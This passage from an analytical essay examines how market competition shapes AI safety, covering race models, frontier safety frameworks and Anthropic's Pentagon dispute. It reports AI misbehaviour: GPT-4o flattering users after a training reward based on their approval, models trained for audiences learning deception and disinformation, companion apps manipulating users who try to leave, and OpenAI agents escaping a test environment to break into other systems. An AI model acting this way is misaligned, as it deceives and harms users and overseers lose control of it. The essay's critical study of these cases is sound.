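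The experiment probably makes buyers look more helpless than they are. A business can test an AI system for months before signing a contract and ask other customers about it. The lemons are also strange, because they were wrong 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so anyone who noticed could profit by doing the opposite of what they advised. The researchers also fixed the price and supply of systems, so they tested buyers' confusion but not Akerlof's prediction that good sellers would leave the market.

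The results about partial labels are more worrying when sellers can respond to the labels. If customers can see a benchmark score but not how the system handles unfamiliar cases, they reward the developer for improving the score. Honest labels on one quality can therefore draw developers' effort away from another.

### Governments want reliability and fewer refusals

Governments buy much of their AI for office work, where they act like cautious businesses. For military systems, Gertz and Kilcrease expect strong demand for reliability and no tolerance for unpredictable behaviour. Governments also have more reason than private buyers to worry about a catastrophe, since they would have to deal with the consequences. They can write safety requirements into their contracts.

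But governments have armies and police, so they may want to use AI in ways a developer forbids. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that governments may press companies to relax their safeguards, and give Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as an example.

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its models: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said it had no interest in either forbidden use, but that a supplier should not decide what the military may do within the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that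 the law did not yet account for AI's ability to combine scattered data into a detailed picture of someone's life.

Anthropic let the Defense Department's deadline pass on 27 February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would declare the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that a hostile country might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. It accepted lawful use in general and said the contract also protected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

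Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that officials had probably punished the company for criticising them in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different law while it considered the case. In May, Gertz and Kilcrease described the dispute as ongoing.

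The department's demands for reliable AI and for AI that does not refuse orders can be reconciled. A reliable system does what its user intends, so a commander would consider a system that refuses an order unreliable. A military customer may therefore pay generously both to reduce an AI system's mistakes and to remove its refusals. Better testing cannot settle a disagreement about which orders the system should accept.

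The contract was small compared with Anthropic's other revenue. The supply-chain label was a bigger threat, because many of Anthropic's business customers also work for the Pentagon and might have dropped Claude to protect their contracts. A government can therefore influence a developer's sales to other buyers as well as to the government itself. But some consumers apparently approved of Anthropic's refusal, since Claude became the top free iPhone app in the United States the day after the deadline. Downloading a free app takes little effort, though, and many people may have just been curious about a company in the news.

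### How a user's approval becomes a training signal

Gertz and Kilcrease expect companies that sell to consumers to concentrate on gaining users and keeping their attention, since both bring in revenue. Pursuing attention can also change the model itself. A chatbot company records which answers users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It can train a second model to predict those ratings and use its predictions as the score in reinforcement learning, just as a coding agent's score comes from software tests. The company can also release two versions of a chatbot to different users and keep the one people use more.

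People sometimes like an answer that is bad for them. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for the user's approval, while a flattering one scores 6 for quality and 9 for approval. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If approval counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5. The two tie when approval counts for a third, so a moderate change in its weight can reverse which answer the model learns to give.

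Something similar happened after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made the problem worse in some cases.

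OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' reaction. It later said this was the wrong decision.

Public complaints led OpenAI to correct the mistake within days, which suggests that consumers punish obvious flattery. A milder version might have pleased the same users for years. Some people were also strongly attached to GPT-4o after the correction. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected to losing its warmer manner that the company quickly restored it for paying customers.

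### Training models to win an audience

Batu El and James Zou, of Stanford University, studied the same pressure in a controlled setting. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), they trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts based on news articles. A third AI model simulated the audience, choosing between messages from the viewpoints of different invented people.

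El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In some versions, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons for its choices. Another AI model then checked each new message against the source material for false claims and other problems. The table gives the main results as percentage increases over the untrained model.

| Task | Gain with the audience | What else increased |
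|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Winning elections | 4.9% larger vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The models became less truthful despite instructions to stick to the facts. Misbehaviour increased in nine out of ten comparisons across both models and all the measures. The audience could see how attractive a message was but not whether it matched the source, so an invented detail that made a product sound better could only help, even though nobody rewarded lying as such.

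An increase of 188.6% means the rate almost tripled, but it could still be low if it started low. AI models acted as both the audience and the main judge, whereas real customers might notice a false claim or return a disappointing product. The experiment therefore shows that the pressure exists, but gives a poor estimate of its strength among people who can learn from experience.

The sales task also complicates the idea that business customers are the safer ones. A company that buys an AI system to write advertisements wants sales, and it has little reason to worry about the people it misleads until they complain or sue. A bank may demand strict accuracy from the AI that checks its accounts but much less from the AI that writes its marketing. Anthropic's *Learning curves* report found that the share of API traffic for sales and outreach, including cold emails to potential customers, at least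 doubled in the three months to February 2026.

### Advertising, companions and the end of Sora

How a consumer product is funded affects how much the developer wants to hold users' attention. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee costs more to serve with each extra hour of use, so the developer wants her to renew but not necessarily to use the product for longer. Advertisers usually pay per view or click, so longer conversations can bring in more money.

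In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers or see people's conversations, and said it did not design ChatGPT to maximise the time people spend on it. Anthropic responded with television advertisements promising to keep Claude ad-free. OpenAI's promises address the most direct conflict of interest, in which an advertiser such as a hotel pays for a recommendation. But OpenAI still benefits when people use the free product often, and outsiders can't easily check how that incentive affects training.

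Companion apps depend even more on attention because they sell an emotional relationship. A study led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), examined how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used manipulation to keep the user there, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, people who received such replies wrote up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. They mostly stayed out of curiosity or anger, and the more manipulative replies also made them more inclined to leave the app for good.

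A company that measures only daily use would keep these manipulative replies, while one that measures whether customers stay for a year might remove them. The consumer market can discourage manipulation, but only if the harm drives people away before the company has earned enough from them. It works least well for lonely people who have few alternatives. Gertz and Kilcrease note that courts are already hearing cases about people who killed themselves or others after intensive conversations with chatbots.

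OpenAI's Sora shows a different limit of the consumer market, where a popular product can still lose money. The app let people make short AI videos and share them in a feed, and it reached a million downloads less than five days after its launch in autumn 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app, which cost more to run than it earned.

Critics had warned that Sora would flood the internet with convincing fakes, but nothing suggests that users left for that reason. If computing becomes cheap enough, a similar app could make money despite having the same faults. Computing costs helped to end Sora but give companies little reason to give up companion chatbots, because text needs far less computing than video.

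## What rivalry does to safety, and when it can raise standards

Researchers have built formal models of a race to the bottom in AI since at least 2013. Some company leaders accept that the danger is real but argue that a race to the top is also possible.

### The original race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability, c, somewhere between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety), and its score is

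score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins, and safety precautions lower a team's score. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect these odds. When µ is large, skill decides most races, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

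In an example with two teams, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. (Armstrong and colleagues think this is realistic, since developers know their resources but not how hard the problem is.) Both teams start with safety at 0.9. If one team cuts its safety to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning rather than losing is worth 0.9 to it, so it gains 0.009. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of 0.01, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005 and leaves a net gain of about 0.004.

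The other team has the same reason to cut. They stop only when safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. Each team's expected payoff has then fallen from 0.45 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster has risen from 10% to 50%. For n teams that know nothing about capabilities, the general result is

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases in which µ is 1, and gives the chance of disaster.

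| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

Adding a team usually increases the danger, because each of the others becomes less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking a risk. The one exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. More teams can then reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. Lower hostility between teams also reduces the danger, because losing to a careful rival is then less bad.

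Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that when all teams know each other's capabilities, the best team always wins but takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of hostility between teams. At full hostility (e = 1), a lead of 0.2 means safety of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, and two evenly matched teams take almost no precautions.

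Commercial rivals are probably less hostile than the first two rows assume, because a company that loses a market to a careful competitor is much better off than one caught in a catastrophe. But companies also learn a lot about each other from product releases and benchmarks. In the model, at half hostility, that knowledge raises the two-team risk from zero to about 40% or more. Nobody has measured µ for AI, so the model is more useful for identifying what makes a race more dangerous than for estimating the danger of this one.

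### What the 2026 models change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the handicap with a limited budget, which each firm divides between speed and safety. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

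Their main result is that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts more of those resources toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Rivalry therefore changes the direction of research as well as its pace, by drawing people and computers away from safety.

The budget also leads to a policy result that the older model could not produce. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on danger depends on the number of firms. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a report on the research by the University of Chicago, where two of the three economists work, explains that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, since each then has room to pursue both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce safety in a market with few firms.

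When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose AGI would earn its builder 100 if there is no catastrophe, every firm would lose 200 if there is one, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever builds it. The winner can expect 60 − 80, or −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while a rival continues can expect −80, so it does better by racing for a chance at −20.

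Making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter firms from racing. If each firm lost 2,000 instead of 200, the winner would expect −740 and a firm that stayed out −800, so racing would still be better by 60. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the timing of deployment. The loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out and has no deterrent effect.

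This logic assumes that a rival will keep racing no matter what the firm does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, call the earlier models static and study two firms that can watch and react to each other. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing in time. Stopping also requires each firm to trust the other to behave rationally.

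In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms always race when risk is low. When risk is high, racing is unstable, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a large lead before its rival finds out.

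So information makes the race more dangerous in the 2013 model and usually safer in these two. The difference comes from timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to lower it. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can respond to a rival's restraint with their own, but only if they can see it. More transparency can still hurt when trust is moderate, because quick news of a rival's decision tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

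Public statements from people in the AI industry fit these models. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies later signed a petition for an international system to slow development, saying that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But these statements also serve the speakers' interests, since a company that would rather not slow down can blame its rivals.

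Two studies disagree about how much one company could achieve by slowing down first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may gain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a much smaller benefit. Gan models the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff extends the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 4.1%. When only one developer adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way, and most of the common rule's benefit disappears.

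Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He set the value of being first high enough to make the developers race at that speed. The figures are therefore useful for comparing policies, but they don't predict what will happen. In one surprising comparison, all developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they published their capability research immediately, because none could get ahead. Gan adds that real publication is slower and less complete, and that it would help foreign rivals.

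### The case for a race to the top

In all these models, safety slows a firm down and attracts no customers or staff. Amodei (2026) disputes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He agrees that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but thinks a company can counteract it by showing that responsible practices are possible and making rivals want to copy them.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry. He thinks people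 underestimate these effects because nobody organises them.

The recruitment story is plausible because a few researchers can make a large difference to a developer, and they can choose among several employers. But it is an anecdote from Amodei, who heads the company that benefits most from it. He doesn't name the practices or the rivals, so outsiders can't check how often the method worked.

In *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), the pressure to raise standards comes from buyers instead. Developers make their money when organisations use AI in real decisions, such as approving a loan or diagnosing a patient. A bank has to defend these decisions to its regulator, and a hospital to its patients. If they can't show who checked the system and who could have stopped it, they will either adopt it slowly or adopt it and hope nothing goes wrong. A developer that can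 show them this makes its product easier to defend, and so should sell more.

Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that this will not happen automatically. If buyers, insurers and investors don't ask, the first developer to improve pays for the improvement and gets nothing back. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a commercial interest in buyers starting to ask.

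Both arguments hold only if people care about a standard and can see whether a company meets it, and if the standard doesn't cost too much. Suppose a safety practice costs a developer $6 million a year and each business customer brings in $100,000 of profit. If 100 of its rivals' customers want the practice and can confirm that the developer follows it, they switch, and the developer gains $10 million. If only half of them can confirm this, it gains $5 million, which is less than the practice costs. If the practice cost $12 million, the developer would lose money even if all 100 switched.

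Once rivals copy the practice, customers have no reason to switch, and the gain disappears. Each developer may still keep the practice because it would lose 100 customers by dropping it. Competition can therefore maintain a standard even when nobody profits from it any longer. But if customers wouldn't notice the change, each developer can save $6 million by dropping the practice.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. But a worried person may still choose the most capable chatbot, since one customer's choice hardly affects the overall risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also predicts that companies will neglect catastrophic risks, but that fierce competition will lead them to spend considerably on preventing many ordinary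 accidents, where a safer product is also a better one.

### Practices that spread

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Laws in California and New York and a European code of practice later drew on these policies. Their adoption by most of Anthropic's main rivals is the best case for a race to the top.

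Competition was not the only reason companies adopted safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's, but Google DeepMind's appeared only in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such policies. Some may have been responding to ministers more than to recruits or customers. Anthropic also says that some companies have introduced filters similar to its own, which block requests for help with biological weapons. These filters are better evidence of higher standards than published policies are, because they change what the product will do.

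A second practice spread much faster. In September 2026, Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company) almost the same access as employees. He made the promise without waiting for rivals. Sam Altman soon committed OpenAI to the same step. Hassabis supported the general direction but said the details needed work.

OpenAI had its own reasons to agree. In July it had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, so it needed to restore confidence. The promise also committed it to fairly little. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that these evaluators can look and warn but have no power to stop anything. A developer can therefore admit them and keep working at full speed.

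### Practices that companies dropped

In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It removed that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Firstpost reported. Anthropic also turned its strictest future security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing its models, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

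This is close to what the race models predict. Anthropic abandoned the promise that would have put it at the greatest disadvantage if rivals did not join in, but kept the safeguards it had already built. Williams and Freund add that the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the admission would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict promise can therefore make a company's other safety information less reliable.

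The promise may never have been as firm as it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in a personal post on the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. If they were right, competition changed Anthropic's stated commitments more than its future behaviour, and outsiders had been giving the company credit for a commitment they could not rely on.

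Anthropic's new policy promises a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if the company has strong evidence that they work better and can match them at a similar cost. This promise supports the race to the top, and Williams and Freund hope others will copy it. They also worry that competitors will treat the removal of the pause as an excuse to weaken their own policies, in which case copying would lower standards.

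Rivalry's effect is less clear in other cases. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI signed its own agreement instead of also refusing. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that models have been revealing less about how they reach their answers, even as company leaders promise more outside oversight. Mills doesn't establish that rivalry caused the change, but most customers would not notice this standard slipping.

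However, a developer can stop for a while and survive. After the July incident, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. By early September it had released GPT-6 Astra, which showed large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Companies therefore exaggerate if they claim that any pause would ruin them. But this pause was short, and OpenAI had an urgent problem of its own to fix, so it provides little evidence about whether a company would stop for a year to reduce a danger that threatened everyone equally.

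The cases suggest that rivals copy practices that outsiders can see and that don't slow them down. The practice most clearly abandoned was the one that might have required a developer to stop. If speed itself is dangerous, rivalry could raise safety spending and still leave most of the danger in place. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54% while the race continues. The common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1%, though all these numbers depend on his assumptions.

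### The price of leading

Amodei admits that his strategy contains a conflict. A company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it is ahead of them, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also says it has made many mistakes, but that its record supports the overall approach.

It is hard to test whether Anthropic has reduced total risk, as he hoped when he helped found it, because nobody can observe the same industry without it. In the 2013 model, with full hostility and no information, adding a third team to a race between two raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. To bring it back to 50%, a newcomer like Anthropic would have to reduce hostility among all the teams by a third, or change the technology so that teams gained less by cutting corners. Publishing safety techniques that barely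 slow development would be one way to do that. Setting a good example would not be enough if rivals copied only the parts that required little sacrifice.

A lead can also improve safety directly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes more care the further ahead it is. This supports Amodei's wish to be in front, but only if his company uses its lead to take precautions rather than to get further ahead. The lead must also be large, which is difficult to maintain when developers break each other's records every few weeks.

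In a footnote, Amodei says that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Anthropic could therefore choose not to lead, which would reduce its influence over its rivals but also put less pressure on them to hurry. How worthwhile this would be depends on how much influence comes from being first and how much from being a large and respected competitor, which Amodei doesn't estimate in his essay. By November he had concluded that the industry needed to slow down, and he proposed laws to make it do so.

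## Whether companies ask if a capability should exist

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each use a frontier safety framework for handling dangerous new models. Staff compare a model's capabilities with a list of danger levels, and the company adds safeguards if the model reaches one. These frameworks are the most detailed public account of what the companies examine before a release, but each covers only the dangers its company chose to list.

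Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed levels poses an acceptable risk "for further development or deployment". Google reviews lesser harms separately, but the framework permits both by default and does not require anyone to give a reason for building a capability.

### The dangers on each list

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI still used it to assess its Astra model in September 2026.

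| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
| Example of a threshold | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | AI can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | AI can change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm |
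| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and trust | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | "The appropriate governance function" |

Google doesn't name the people behind that last phrase. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and criticises the company's reliance on its own judgement.

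Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, even though hacking was the reason it withheld Mythos. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for manipulation, which the company removed in April 2025, saying it would deal with it through its terms of service, for example by restricting political campaigning (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, OpenAI listed manipulation again, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, in a separate document called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document explains how OpenAI meets a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice, which lists the same four dangers (OpenAI, 2026). A legal requirement therefore seems to have led OpenAI to restore manipulation to its public list.

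OpenAI's criteria explain many of the other gaps. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific, measurable threats. To qualify, a threat must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. A bioweapon fits these criteria well, but job losses spread over ten years and a slow rise in loneliness do not, even if the total harm is large.

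The latest revisions mostly refine the existing lists. In April 2026 Google added "tracked" levels for dangers that are significant but not severe. In July Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research. Part of that threshold requires AI progress to run at twice its normal rate. If computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate means an improvement of about 81-fold. Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace does not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

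Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August, after its model Astra came close to the highest danger level for hacking. New monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, which is a lot for a company facing competition. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, called "Critical", and would need stronger safeguards for release. Reaching even the highest danger level therefore leads to conditions on release rather than a ban.

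### What happens when a rival is less careful

All three companies take their rivals' behaviour into account. If another public model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. It can also accept weaker protection against model theft if similar models have weaker protection. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

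The reasoning is sound for one company but can fail for an industry. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models with weak safeguards, and criminals use whichever is easiest. If one company improves its safeguards, the criminals switch to the other four and the harm hardly falls. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds almost nothing to the harm, even though the five together cause all of it.

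Anthropic promises to publish its view of the total danger as well as its own contribution to it, and to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. But the promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make the same argument. Amodei has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic will seldom have a large enough lead to meet the first condition.

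### Checks before building and checks before release

Google assesses a new model against its danger levels before first releasing it outside the company. If the model could help criminals, Google must have safeguards against misuse in place before that release, but not before using the model internally or developing it further. This makes sense if outsiders are the main danger, but it lets Google finish building a capability before anyone has to justify it.

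In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed moving the check earlier by requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved. A team could satisfy all of them and still train a model to do something most people would prefer it not do.

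Many companies have at least considered halting development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for doing so in eight companies' policies, out of at least 12 that it examined. The count predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. The conditions generally concern missing safeguards, so a company can resume once it has them in place.

Anthropic comes closest to asking whether a model should exist. Every three to six months it publishes a report in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. These reports are serious work, and the part of its *Risk Report* (2026) on models that might sabotage human work runs to more than 60 pages. But Anthropic's policy limits the risks it weighs to catastrophes, while the benefits can include anything good for the world. Judging a model as a whole also hides choices about its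 individual capabilities. The benefits of a model that helps to find new drugs might easily justify its overall risks, but that wouldn't show whether the company should also have trained it to act as a romantic partner.

### Where companies deal with the missing questions

Companies do consider some of these questions elsewhere. Anthropic's usage policy forbids erotic chat, an issue OpenAI struggled with. Anthropic has also written a constitution describing the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, and not to encourage dependence that users would regret on reflection. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models.

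These rules mainly govern how a finished model behaves and what customers may do with it. They are easier to change than a trained ability, and the company that writes them also interprets them. OpenAI can use its test for emotional reliance, for example, without deciding whether it should sell artificial companions at all.

Anthropic's safety policy also gives some attention to concentration of power. It includes a threshold for automated research partly because very fast progress could upset the global balance of power. Anthropic recommends that developers at this level prevent even their own chief executives from getting around the rules on use. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone.

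None of the three frameworks sets a threshold for job loss. Amodei counts "serious economic disruption" among AI's main risks, and Anthropic's economists study hiring in detail. Their research could inform a decision to hold back a product, but Anthropic has published no rule for how much unemployment would lead it to do so.

Google's 2018 AI principles publicly listed purposes the company would not serve, including weapons and surveillance that broke international norms. In February 2025 Google replaced the list with a general promise to weigh benefits against risks. In announcing the change, its executives pointed to global competition and said democracies should lead in AI. Google had therefore judged some purposes illegitimate and later withdrew that judgment. Google can still refuse the same work under the new promise, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a specific commitment to do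 so.

### What experts worry about most

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, offer one way to judge whether these omissions matter. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

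Assuming organisations took no new precautions, the experts gave dangerous capabilities and competition between developers the highest average severity of the 24 risks. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition. With practical precautions, they still put the chance above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. None of the three frameworks has a threshold for the last three.

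The percentages are less reliable than the ranking because "catastrophe" covers very different amounts of harm: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. American agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by that measure a million deaths would be at least a hundred times worse than the financial threshold. Unemployment could pass that threshold while doing far less harm than a pandemic.

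The experts also thought each of the 24 risks had more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with precautions. If the risks were independent, that would imply at least a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The implied chance is lower because the risks overlap heavily; a cyberattack, for example, might count under several headings. Still, the figures look high for events this extreme, and Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

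The ranking still suggests that the frameworks are too narrow. A developer could reply that a framework works better if it covers a few dangers well, and that nobody knows how to test a model for its effect on inequality. Those are fair reasons to leave inequality out of a pre-release test, but weaker reasons to have no procedure for considering it before choosing what to train.

### Three products that companies held back

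In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos only to selected companies and software maintainers, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. This went beyond its written policy, which had no threshold for hacking. The policy's change log lists none among later amendments either, so managers apparently used their own judgement. Concern for the public is a plausible motive, but Anthropic also had reason to fear blame for a wave of attacks, and it was short of computing power, which a limited release would save. By November it was selling Fable 5.2, from the same family of models, to the public, so the decision was more a delay of general access than a refusal.

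Of the three cases, only OpenAI's adult mode depended on what the product was for. In October 2025, Sam Altman defended the plan by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that staff and investors had raised concerns about the product's effects, and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on its main business. OpenAI closed Sora the same month, which fits the wish to concentrate on its main business. Liability may also have mattered, since families were already suing over conversations with chatbots. Moral objections probably contributed, but OpenAI already wanted fewer products when they were raised.

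On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and named no algorithms and published no methods. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* describes how the company has also changed its rules for customers to prevent new ways of breaking widely used cryptography.

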